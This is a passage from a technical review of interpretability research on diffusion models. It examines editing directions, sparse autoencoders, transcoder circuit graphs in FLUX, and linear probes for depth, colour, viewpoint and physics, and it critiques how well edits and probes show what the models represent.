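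*FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024) edits images along directions in the attention outputs of FLUX.1-dev. The user supplies a word such as "eyeglasses", so the method is not unsupervised. At each edited block and timestep, it computes the attention output for the original prompt, the edit word and an empty prompt. It removes the part of the edit word's output that lies along the empty prompt's output, and adds a multiple of the remainder to the original output. A mask limits the edit to patches that respond strongly to the word. For broad style changes, the method edits the summary of the prompt instead. FluxSpace therefore computes a new vector for eyeglasses for each image and timestep rather than using a fixed one.

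Dalva and colleagues measured FluxSpace's disentanglement on 60 images and two attributes. For eyeglasses, its edited images had a CLIP similarity of 0.942 to the originals, compared with 0.864 for LEDITS++, an editor based on SDXL. But they matched the edit description less well (0.318 against 0.372), so FluxSpace may have preserved the images better partly because its edits were weaker. Fifty people rated how well each method made the edit while keeping the face, and gave FluxSpace 4.19 out of 5 and the next best method 3.34. Unlike the NoiseCLR table, these tests don't show which other attributes changed.

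A few channels may come closer to a counterpart of h-space. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) studied channels whose average activations are far larger than the rest in five transformer models. Setting these channels to zero ruined the images, while zeroing the same number of low-activation channels had little effect. This is partly to be expected, because removing the largest activations is a much bigger disturbance. Copying the channels between images is more informative. The paper generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, and copied the largest channels from the first run into the second within the region of the main subject. The resulting image moved towards the first prompt and kept much of the second image's content, as in the h-space swaps between faces.

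### Which h-space properties carry over

Kwon and colleagues claimed that h-space is homogeneous, linear, robust and consistent across timesteps. None of these transformer studies repeats their tests, but some provide partial evidence.

Homogeneity has the most support. SliderSpace trains each adapter to have the same effect across different starting noises. ELROND, which also found directions in Flux Schnell, adds the same vector to every image of a concept. Its examples include changes to a dog's breed and a person's pose, but it reports no measurements for Flux Schnell. FluxSpace doesn't test homogeneity because it computes a new direction for each image.

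FluxSpace assumes that attention outputs behave linearly, and shows that smiles and apparent sex change gradually as the edit strength increases. It does not measure whether doubling a vector doubles the change, or whether the effects of two vectors are additive.

The h-space robustness test added random vectors to the activations. ELROND's comparison with random directions used SDXL, so it provides no evidence about transformers. Turri and colleagues found that zeroing channels with small activations does little harm, but a random vector would also disturb the channels with large activations.

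Consistency across timesteps is the hardest property to judge. FluxSpace recomputes its directions at every step. ELROND uses one vector throughout, but adds it to the text embedding, which is the same at every step, and the network can adapt its response to the timestep. Neither method shows whether a fixed vector added to a transformer's image activations would keep its meaning throughout denoising.

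## Sparse features and circuits inside the denoiser

PCA can find no more directions than the activations have dimensions, and it forces those directions to be perpendicular. Both limits are restrictive for a model that can draw almost anything. The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 holds 1,280 numbers at each position of its grid. Far more than 1,280 kinds of thing can appear in a picture, but any one picture contains only a few of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, this sparsity lets a network have more features than dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions aren't all perpendicular, so features can interfere with each other. The interference is small as long as few features are active at once.

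### A dictionary larger than the space

A sparse autoencoder looks for such features by rewriting an activation x as a code z and then rebuilding x from the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code has many more entries than x, often 16 times as many or more, and column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

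The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards codes with few and small entries. The second term also weakens the features that remain. If a feature's true strength is 1, its direction has length 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when its strength in the code is 0.9. Many researchers therefore drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of the code.

Suppose a layer's activation is a vector of two numbers, and glasses, hats and beards have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If every face has exactly one of the three features, and each is equally common, the activations have a variance of 0.5 in every direction. PCA therefore can't single out one pair of axes, and two axes are too few to give each feature its own. A sparse autoencoder with three features can separate them by taking the inner product of the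 activation with each direction. For a face with glasses, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, so only the glasses feature is active.

This fails when the features occur together. Glasses and a hat add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the same encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so glasses and the hat each get half their true strength. All three features add up to (0, 0), the same as a face with none of them. This interference is much weaker in large spaces. The cosine between two random directions in 1,280 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here.

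Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024), in *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to h-space. They report that changing one feature at a single timestep was enough to change the image meaningfully, whereas Asyrp adds its shift throughout the early part of sampling.

### What different layers contain

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They passed photographs through the model with an empty prompt, pooled each layer's activations over all positions, and limited each code to 32 active features. They looked at the images that activated each feature most. On photographs of pets, bottleneck features grouped images by their arrangement, such as animals on a blanket or dogs in profile. Features in the second decoder block responded to breeds, such as Persian cats and Newfoundland dogs, and features in the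 third responded to things like grass.

Their main measure of how specific a feature is is the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten images that activate it most. This is an odd choice because the numbering is arbitrary. A feature that responds equally to breeds 1 and 2 scores 0.5, while one that responds equally to breeds 1 and 37 scores 18. The pet dataset has 37 breeds, so ten random images would score about 10. The four layers scored between 8.6 and 9.9, which is hardly better.

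Kim and colleagues also trained classifiers on features from the same layers, and their results give clearer evidence. The classifiers identified the breed in 70.0% of photographs using features from the bottleneck and 88.6% using features from the second decoder block. Features from the best block of DiT, a transformer, also gave 88.6%. The bottleneck did relatively better on Caltech-101, whose categories, such as elephants and sailing ships, differ more in shape. On that dataset, its features also had a much lower label spread than the second decoder block's (9.4 against 21.3).

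The best timestep also depended on the task. Nearly clean images (t = 25 out of 1,000) worked best for breeds, while for Caltech-101 the label spread was lowest at t = 200. These results concern what information can be read from a layer. Kim and colleagues did not change any features during generation, so they did not test whether the denoiser uses them.

### Moving objects early, changing style later

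Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) did make such changes in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each autoencoder takes as input what a cross-attention block adds to the activations at one position in the image, so its features can be located in the image.

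To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used pretrained vision models to outline and label the objects. A feature gets an object's name if the area where it is active and the object's outline have an intersection over union (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover) above 0.5. This avoids asking a language model to guess what a set of pictures has in common, but it limits the names to objects the vision models can detect.

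With these names, Tinaz and colleagues predicted where each noun in a new prompt would appear in the image. At the first sampling step, when the predicted image P_t is still a featureless blur, predictions from the bottleneck features had an average intersection over union of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size have this score when 41% of each overlaps the other. The prediction is rough, but it shows that the layout has begun to form inside the network before it is visible in P_t. Accuracy improved little after the middle of sampling.

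Tinaz and colleagues next tried to force a bee, a book or a dog into one quarter of the image. They added the object's feature directions to the original activations inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. Editing the autoencoder's code and decoding it would damage the image regardless of the edit, because the autoencoder does not reconstruct its input exactly. Their method protects the image by leaving the part of the activations that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct unchanged. For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence of how much of the layer the dictionary has captured.

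The paper describes the edit as equivalent to setting the features to zero outside the quarter. The published formula has a stronger effect than that, because it subtracts each direction once even where the feature was already inactive.

Early in sampling, edits moved the objects to the chosen quarter. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these edits had to be strong because skip connections and the separate pass without a prompt carry information around them. In the middle of sampling, edits no longer changed the layout. Adding the book features to one corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the large book where it was. Adding a "cartoon" feature early changed the layout but not the style, while adding it in the middle gave the picture a cartoon look without moving anything. Near the end, both layout and style edits changed only small details.

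The layout result agrees with earlier evidence that large choices become fixed first. It is less clear why early style edits failed. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step, then matched them to features in the other autoencoders by comparing word embeddings of the labels. Those labels are names of objects, so the early feature matched to "cartoon" may never have been a style feature.

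### Tying features to named concepts

He and colleagues choose the concept first and then look for the feature. They train an autoencoder on the bottleneck of a face model, with 65,536 features for 512 channels. A second step learns a vector w_i for each feature so that the shift

Δh = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + b

adds a smile, using the same CLIP loss as Asyrp. They then pick the feature with the largest weights and test it alone, with the shift α · z_i · w_i, where α sets the strength.

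They call this a causal probe of the sparse feature, but w_i is a new vector trained with CLIP supervision to produce a smile, rather than the feature's own direction, which is column i of the autoencoder's decoder. The feature only sets how strongly w_i is applied at each position, so the edit could work even if the feature had little to do with smiling. Their classification test also suggests that the link between a single feature and smiling is weak. The top feature alone distinguished smiling from non-smiling faces with 67% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and it took 16 features to reach 99%. For large noses, 16 features reached only 82%.

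They score the edits with the Editing Precision Ratio, the ratio of intended to unrelated change also used for the earlier Asyrp figures. It uses absolute changes, so removing smiles counts as much as adding them. The table compares the method with the best of five editing methods and with inverting and regenerating the photograph without editing it.

| Attribute | One sparse feature | Best other method | No edit |
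|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 0.68 |
| Large nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 0.77 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 0.76 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.11 |

Only the lead on smiling is substantial. The other leads range from 0.03 to 0.13, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.2 in the scores for individual images, and the test used just 32 photographs. The ratio for smiling stayed nearly constant as the single-feature edit grew stronger, but fell when He and colleagues edited several features at once. This is some evidence that the single-feature edit is cleaner, regardless of where its meaning comes from.

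Their autoencoder's reconstruction error fell at every step, from 0.093 to 0.006, as the dictionary grew from 16 to 512 times the number of channels, so these results don't determine how many features there are. What counts as one feature depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary may split "smile" into closed and open smiles, for example.

### Drawing what activates a feature

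Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, which works only if those images have something obvious in common. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) instead generate an image that activates the feature. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, adapts a technique used on image classifiers. It runs a compressed image through the U-Net as far as the chosen layer, then uses the gradient to change the image to make the feature more active. After 100 of these steps, the VAE decodes the result.

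The optimisation method needs several additions to work on diffusion models. A feature may be active at only some timesteps, so the method finds up to three timesteps where the feature is most often among the strongest and treats each one separately. Before every pass, it can add the right amount of noise for that timestep, since the U-Net is trained on noisy inputs. It also starts from an image that the model generated while the researchers amplified the same feature, because starting from random noise produced only fine-grained static.

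Researchers applied an existing sparse autoencoder to one decoder layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 artistic styles. Single channels of the layer gave muddled results, and one produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Many of the sparse features gave recognisable subjects, including roses, cables and human figures.

The training images that most strongly activated feature 9984 had no common object or texture. The optimised images showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, whatever the timestep or starting picture. After seeing these strokes, Szokalski and Modrzejewski looked at the training images again and noticed that they shared a diagonal composition.

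However, amplifying feature 9984 during generation produced generic-looking pictures with no consistent diagonal structure. A feature can therefore respond to a property without being able to create it, at least when amplified alone. The result also removes a worry about circularity for this feature, because the diagonals could not simply have come from the starting picture.

The diagonal reading is plausible but still rests on visual inspection. For each feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski kept the better-looking of two versions, one with added noise and one without, which favours images that look meaningful. The optimised images also activated feature 9984 at 10.6, while ordinary images reached only 3 or 4, so they may exaggerate one of several things the feature responds to. A direct test would compare its activations when the same objects are drawn along a diagonal and along a horizontal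 line.

### Tracing one feature to its sources

None of these methods explains why a feature becomes active. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces a feature back to earlier features that raise or lower its activation. The experiments are mainly on FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer that makes an image in four steps. Its first 19 blocks process text and image tokens with separate weights, and the two streams exchange information only through attention.

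Between attention layers, each token passes through a small network called an MLP, whose nonlinearity makes it hard to follow a sparse feature from one side to the other. A transcoder solves this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, which instead reconstructs a single activation. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one per stream in each of the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each. In a comparison on three blocks, transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders for the same number of active features.

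The tracing then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on one prompt and choose a feature, a position and a denoising step.
2. Record the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers, and treat them as constants.
3. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add back the transcoder's error on this input.

With the set of active features held fixed, everything between two features is now linear. The target's input, before ReLU and apart from a constant, is a sum:

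target = Σ (activation of feature i × weight of i) + errors + contributions of the original inputs

A single backward pass gives all the weights. Suppose a "red" feature on the words "stop sign" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5, while a "white" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of −1. They contribute +6 and −3 to a feature for red regions in the image. The method repeats the backward pass for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 passes, then merges copies of a feature at different positions and removes weak links. The graph for an image feature typically has about 310 nodes and takes 40 minutes to compute.

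### Testing the graphs by changing images

Across 20 image features, the text stream's share of the total influence in the graphs fell from 90% at the first sampling step to 5% at the last. Interventions followed the same pattern. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. Likewise, only early suppression removed a watercolour style. This does not necessarily conflict with the style edits that worked in the middle of sampling in Stable Diffusion, because the first two of the four steps here cover half of the noise range.

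Another test used prompts in which an object's usual colour overrides the requested one, such as "a white stop sign" that comes out red. In the graph for the red feature, the words for the object push towards red, while "white" pushes against it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three others and compared several ways of choosing those three. One annotator judged 240 images for each method without knowing which method produced them.

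| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three most specific to the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus three often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Using the graph worked clearly better than suppressing the red feature alone. Its advantage over using the features that are often active with the red feature was not statistically significant for colour, and the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points when a vision-language model judged the results. The graph's advantage was larger on FLUX.1-dev, which samples in 50 steps. The graph also did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but it destroyed a third of the objects there.

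Mazur and colleagues suppress a feature in this test by multiplying its activation by −80, rather than setting it to zero. This makes the activation negative, which ReLU never allows in the transcoder itself. The experiments show that pushing hard against these directions changes the colour, but not that the stop sign would have been white if the features had just been inactive.

Strength alone cannot explain every effect, though. One feature in layer 12 responds to reflections in water, and a similar feature in layer 11 ranked as its main source in the graph. Multiplying the layer 11 feature by −30 weakened or removed the reflection in 44 of 85 images and left the water intact in 38 of those. With the layer 12 feature, the water stayed intact in only 18 of 48 such images. Two control features that ranked far lower in the graph changed none of the 85 images at the same strength.

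Feature names are still unreliable because they come from the words or image regions where a feature is active. The model drew 5.3 objects on average when prompted for five. Amplifying the text features for "five" raised this to 6.4, and amplifying those for "four" gave 5.5. Features for larger numerals produced more objects when amplified, so they do affect quantity, but a label like "five" is a poor description of what they do. Judging the results of an intervention can be just as uncertain. Human annotators found that one intervention turned a baseball bat into an unrecognisable stick in 87.5% of images, while the vision-language model's judgements gave 37.5%.

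### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Mazur and colleagues tested the transcoders by replacing all 32 MLPs at once, without adding back the transcoders' errors. The resulting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. They kept the same composition and style but differed in textures and small objects. With the errors added back, the match at a single step is nearly perfect by construction, even for a bad transcoder.

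A more useful check is how much of a target's input the finished graph assigns to features. The table gives averages over 86 graphs.

| Source | Image features | Text features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Errors | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Noisy image and prompt embeddings | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Weak links left out | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The errors include what the transcoders failed to reproduce and the influence of features that the search did not have time to trace. For image features, which are closest to the picture, more than half of the explanation is therefore missing or consists of raw inputs. A graph can look complete even when the deciding influence is in an error node.

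The last check tests whether the graphs predict what happens in the original model. For each graph, the researchers removed the 30 most influential features from that model one at a time and measured the change in the other 29. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect which others. But the comparison uses only the size of each effect, not its sign, so it does not test whether the graphs correctly distinguish features that excite another feature from those that suppress it.

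That distinction matters for their claim that a text feature active on the word "dog" suppresses cat features. Inverting this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in 1 of 36 images. Doing both worked in 13 of 36. However, as Mazur and colleagues point out, the intervention strengths also differed between these conditions, so it is uncertain how much inverting the text feature contributed.

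It is also unclear whether this suppressor would appear in a second training run. The objective can have many solutions of similar quality, and the case studies rely on one set of transcoders. The results on the other two models are encouraging for the method, but each model had its own dictionary, and the researchers had to search again for suitable features in each. A simple test would be to retrain the transcoders from a different random start, match the features by their directions, and see which links in the graphs reappear.

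Even a stable graph would cover only part of the model. It describes one feature at one step for one prompt. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it can trace "red" from a word to a region of the image but can't show why that region attended to that word. The graphs cover only 16 blocks, and every edit passes through the 41 blocks after those before it reaches the image.

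## Whether a direction that edits an image explains the model

A circuit graph is meant to explain one feature by tracing its causes through the network. Researchers who study latent directions often skip this tracing. They add a vector v to the activations, see that faces smile, and conclude that the model represents smiling as v. That conclusion combines four claims, and the edit directly tests only the claim that v can cause a smile.

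| Claim | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Moving along v can make a face smile | Add v to new images, and compare it with random vectors of equal length from equally variable directions |
| The model uses v when it generates smiles by itself | Hold the activations' component along v constant in ordinary runs, and count how many smiles disappear |
| v changes nothing else | Measure other attributes with classifiers that had no part in finding v |
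| v covers the whole concept | Remove v, then check whether some kinds of smile survive and whether a classifier can still detect smiling in what remains |

A direction can add a smile to an image even if the model doesn't use it to produce smiles in ordinary runs. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the decoder draws a smile of strength h₁ + h₂. In ordinary runs h₁ varies between 0 and 1, while h₂ is always 0. Adding 1 to h₂ makes an unsmiling face smile, and subtracting 1 cancels a smile that h₁ produced. This makes h₂ an excellent direction for editing smiles, but holding it at 0 would not change any ordinary picture. Asyrp's smile shift also works in reverse, but that doesn't tell us whether the model uses that direction.

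*From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes suitable tests for a vision transformer, a network that analyses images and does not generate them. One test removes the direction w that a depth probe reads:

h′ = h − (h · w)w, where w has length 1

It then repeats the removal with ten random directions for comparison. Another test takes pairs of images with very different depths and copies the component along w from one to the other, leaving the remaining 767 dimensions unchanged. Copying would suit h-space well because it uses only amounts of v that occur naturally. In the two-number example, copying h₁ from a smiling face would transfer the smile, and copying h₂ would do nothing. The existing h-space swaps exchange all the bottleneck activations at once, so they cannot show whether any one direction matters. A test of coverage would also have to include the skip connections, since the bottleneck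 does not carry all the information about the image.

### Where the inference goes wrong

When one of Park and colleagues' directions gives a woman a beard, it also turns her into a man. The model may have a single direction for both changes, or the direction v may mix two separate ones. Or v may affect only the beard, and the remaining denoising steps may change the rest of the face to match because few women in the training data have beards. The finished picture looks the same in all three cases. Comparing the predicted image P_t just before and after one edited step would help identify the third case, because a change of sex that appears only in later steps comes from how the sampler completes the picture.

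Large edits can also push activations outside their usual range. If ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1 along v and an edit adds 5 to an average one, the decoder receives a value that a Gaussian variable would exceed about once in 3.5 million draws. Its response to that value is weak evidence of how it behaves between −1 and 1. A realistic image isn't much reassurance, since later denoising steps can repair some of the damage. Reporting edit strength in standard deviations would help readers judge how far an edit departs from ordinary activations.

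When people choose directions by eye, some can seem meaningful by chance. Suppose someone looks at 256 meaningless directions, with eight faces for each, and every direction is equally likely to strengthen or weaken a given attribute in each face. All eight faces will change the same way in 1 case out of 128. With ten attributes to look for, about 20 directions will seem meaningful. On average, only 0.08 of those 20 would change the same attribute in the same way on eight new faces. Most real searches would produce fewer chance matches, because many random changes are too faint to name, but a paper should still report how many candidates the researchers looked at, as Zhang and colleagues did for their learned shifts.

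### The case for taking edits seriously

Interventions are still better evidence than correlations. A classifier may detect smiling at the bottleneck even if no later layer uses that information, whereas an edit shows that later layers respond to the change.

One can argue for a stronger conclusion because the decoder trained only on activations that occur during ordinary denoising. If it turns v into a well-formed smile on many faces, while most vectors of the same length do nothing recognisable, then something close to v probably occurred with smiles during training.

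This is a good argument, but it shows only that the model probably uses the direction in ordinary generation. In ELROND's experiment with coloured shapes, the model responded strongly to two directions that corresponded to no factor in its training data. A clean edit is therefore a reason to run the removal test, which is still needed to check for ordinary use.

### Depth and layout in Stable Diffusion

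Unlike a smile, distance from the camera is not directly visible in pixels. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for depth in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 2D images without depth measurements. They generated images in 15 steps and kept 617 of them, 246 for training and 371 for testing. They used two existing vision models to label each finished image with a mask of its main object and a map of relative depth, because the distance to a generated object cannot be measured.

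They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the model's self-attention activations. They scored the predicted masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. By the last step, the average Dice score was 0.85 for the trained model and at most 0.30 for a copy with random weights. The depth errors were 0.47 for the trained model and 0.95 for the copy. Most of this information was available early. At step 5, the Dice score was already 0.84, although the decoded image still looked like noise and a probe on the VAE's activations scored only 0.15.

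To test whether these activations affect the picture, Chen and colleagues moved each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically in a 512-pixel image. During the first five denoising steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the moved mask, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Across 1,855 edits, the median Dice score between the new object and the moved mask was 0.69, compared with 0.46 if the object had stayed where it was. Similar edits to the depth map lowered the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

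A random disturbance would be unlikely to move objects towards chosen targets this reliably, so activations in these layers can control layout. The evidence about the probe's own direction is less exact. The gradient of a linear probe points along its weight vector, but the experiment used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each component of the gradient separately. Every channel at a given position therefore moves by roughly the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, even if it normally hardly varies. The experiment also never removes the depth signal from an ordinary run, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on that signal.

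*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) extended the probing to shadows, occlusion and which objects support others. When Stable Diffusion's features were added to a model that estimates surface orientation, it beat the original model's published results on most measures after 1,000 training iterations, compared with 45,000 for the original. The features evidently contain a good deal of geometry that another network can read, but this doesn't show what Stable Diffusion itself does with it.

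### A viewpoint that a probe can read but an edit cannot turn

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered pairs of spheres from many camera positions, keeping each sphere's centre at the same pixel. A model could therefore infer the viewing direction only from perspective, shading, shadows and the floor. In all eight models tested, four of them diffusion models, the difference between the activations at the two spheres traced a circle as the camera moved. The circle lay in the same plane in every scene. In PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, this plane accounted for 71% of the variation in those differences along a camera path.

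The probes also worked at camera positions far from those used to fit them, estimating the direction to within 6 to 8 degrees for seven of the models. Decoders that used measured sizes and shadows did about as well as the probes at familiar positions, but their errors rose to at least 63 degrees at the distant ones. So the activations seem to hold something more general than a few image measurements.

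Ding tried to turn the camera by setting the plane's coordinates to a new direction at several blocks throughout generation and, separately, by guiding the image with the gradient of a probe. The objects changed but the viewpoint did not, even though the plane carries direction information to later blocks. Ding attributes this to those blocks reading the plane at the objects. Someone who had found the plane through edits alone would probably have named it after the changes to the objects and missed its link to the camera.

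### Colour in StyleGAN and in diffusion models

Successful edits are also weak evidence of how the rest of a space is organised. For *ColorwAI*, Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma (2024) trained a StyleGAN and a diffusion model on museum photographs of textiles. For each model, they labelled each of 1,000 images with one of 19 main colours, used linear classifiers to find a direction for each colour, and compared the angles between the directions.

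In StyleGAN, colours that look alike had similar directions, with beige near yellow, yellow near orange, and blue near green. In the diffusion model's h-space, at timestep 350, the directions for a blue and some orange-yellow tones were the most similar. Yet the same editing method changed colours about equally well in both models, scoring 0.89 in StyleGAN and 0.88 in the diffusion model on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The diffusion experiments covered the noisy image as well as h-space.

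Sampling error may explain part of the contrast. Each colour's direction was estimated from about 50 examples on average, in a space of 512 dimensions for StyleGAN and about 18,000 for h-space. The h-space directions are therefore probably much noisier, and repeating the comparison with a second set of images would show whether the strange similarities persist. Schaerf (2024), in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, suggests other reasons, including that h-space differs at every timestep and retains information about position in the image. She also calls the term "semantic" ill-defined, and h-space may be semantic only in the sense that it has useful editing directions.

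Colour is more orderly in the compressed images of latent diffusion models. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) encoded 300 plain coloured images and ran PCA on the average of each encoding. Three components accounted for 99.8% of the variance. The first followed brightness, and hues formed a circle in the plane of the other two. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in FLUX.1-dev, where saturation is the distance from a black-to-white axis. They used it to predict an image's colours partway through generation and to change them without training. The VAEs of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image organise colour similarly.

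These results are compatible with the textile study, because the VAE's decoder has only the compressed image to work from and so needs colour there in a usable form, while h-space has no such requirement. Plain images also differ in only three numbers, so three components are less surprising. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) points out that such images don't show how colour is encoded alongside the content of real pictures. Using only the channel that mainly carries orange and blue, Arias and colleagues recovered 56% of the structure that the full code preserves in greyscale shapes. The match with human vision is also loose. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) reports that colour similarities in Stable Diffusion's VAE are fragmented and agree weakly with the differences people can detect.

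### Motion and gravity, checked against exact values

Labels for depth and colour come from the pictures themselves, but a physics simulator offers an independent standard because it records each object's speed and the strength of gravity exactly. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) rendered 200 clips each of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects. They added noise to the clips, ran three video diffusion transformers on them, and trained linear probes on the activations.

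R² is the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction accounts for. Predicting gravity from one compressed frame gave an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, even without noise. Predicting it from the activations at the same frame gave 0.41 to 0.81. Gravity is visible only in how motion changes over time, so the transformers must have combined several frames and stored the result at the object's position.

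Kneifl and colleagues then pushed the activations along the probe's direction for rolling right, using only starting noises that normally made the ball roll left. In all three models, this reversed the ball's direction more often than a prompt asking for a rightward roll did, and pushing along the leftward direction never reversed it. They could not steer other physical properties this way. Their best probes for those properties average over many positions, and adding one such average vector everywhere did not work. As with viewpoint, the failure may reflect a poor intervention, so it doesn't prove that the model ignores the property.

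*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) looked for causal effects by corrupting one block at a time during video generation and measuring the change in physical plausibility. But it measured plausibility with probes on the model's own activations, so a lower score could mean either that the video was less plausible or only that the corruption had disturbed the probe's reading. It would be safer to have the videos scored by a judge that doesn't rely on those activations.

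Researchers can read too much into even an accurate probe. At every step, a diffusion model turns its activations into a prediction of the clean output, so a probe on the activations may beat a simple readout of that prediction only because the activations are easier to read. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) tests this with models that generate human movement as joint positions. Balance and the rate at which a jumping body falls can be calculated exactly from those positions.

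A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the activations predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for balance calculated directly from the predicted motion. But a carefully tuned nonlinear readout of the predicted motion reached 0.89, and adding the activations did not improve it. The activations did help predict the fall rate of jumps, raising R² from 0.35 to 0.43, but this gain shrank to less than 0.02 by 60% of the way through.

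In the depth experiment, Chen and colleagues compared their probes with vision models applied to the decoded noisy image, but not with a trained readout of the predicted image P_t. A good readout might also recover much of the early depth signal. The signal would then be less hidden, but the finding that changing the activations moves objects would still hold.

### What stays the same in a sequence and what changes

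Some properties of a sequence persist while others change, which gives a clue about its factors that single images lack. In a video of someone talking, the person's identity stays fixed while their expression changes. *DiffSDA* (Zisling, Naiman and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to train a diffusion autoencoder without labels. A recurrent network processes the whole sequence and produces one static code, along with a small changing code for each frame. The denoiser reconstructs each frame from its noisy version, the static code and that frame's changing code. The same design works for video, audio and other time series, apart from the choice of encoder.

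Training uses only the denoising loss. Zisling and colleagues argue that the static code cannot hold what changes because every frame shares it, while the changing codes are too small to hold much of what stays the same. Their experiments support this division, but the design doesn't guarantee it. For example, the static code could describe the entire motion, while each changing code held only its frame's position in the sequence. The denoiser would still have all the information it needs.

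Swapping codes between sequences tests for this failure. If the static code describes one person turning left, combining it with the changing codes from a video of someone nodding should reveal it. The researchers show swaps on videos of faces and of people practising tai chi. They also apply PCA to the codes to find finer factors within each, so this step has the weaknesses of PCA again. Unlike earlier methods, theirs allows the static and changing codes to depend on each other, and they report that this improved generation quality by 13%.

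### Recovering the variables behind a video

Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, aim for a stronger result, in which each number in a code matches one physical variable, such as a position. They also want to recover which variables influence which others at the next moment. They train a diffusion model on video, freeze it, and invert every frame to a latent. A small added network learns to map each latent to a code by contrasting frames from different times or conditions, such as different commands to a robot.

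This extra information makes a guarantee possible. If it changes the behaviour of the variables in sufficiently varied ways, and several other conditions hold, the method recovers each variable up to reordering and an invertible rescaling. The diffusion model must also keep all the information about the physical state.

The experiments used simulated falling bodies, a robotics benchmark and a two-legged robot. For the two versions of the method that the theory covers, a nonlinear regression recovered the physical state from the code almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.998. But the average correlation between individual code numbers and their best-matching variables was only 0.63 to 0.70. Rotating two independent variables of equal variance by 45 degrees would give similar correlations of 0.71, while still allowing perfect recovery of both. Nonlinear rescaling would also lower the correlations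 without mixing the variables, so the scores alone don't prove that the variables are mixed, but they don't confirm a one-to-one match either.

The method exactly recovered the graph of influences for falling bodies, but Sandilya and colleagues had first aligned the codes with the known physical variables and supplied the correct number of causes for each one. The aligned codes matched the true state almost exactly (R² near 1), so the result mainly tests the last step of the procedure. An earlier VAE-based method did almost as well, with an average F1 score of 0.98 out of 1.

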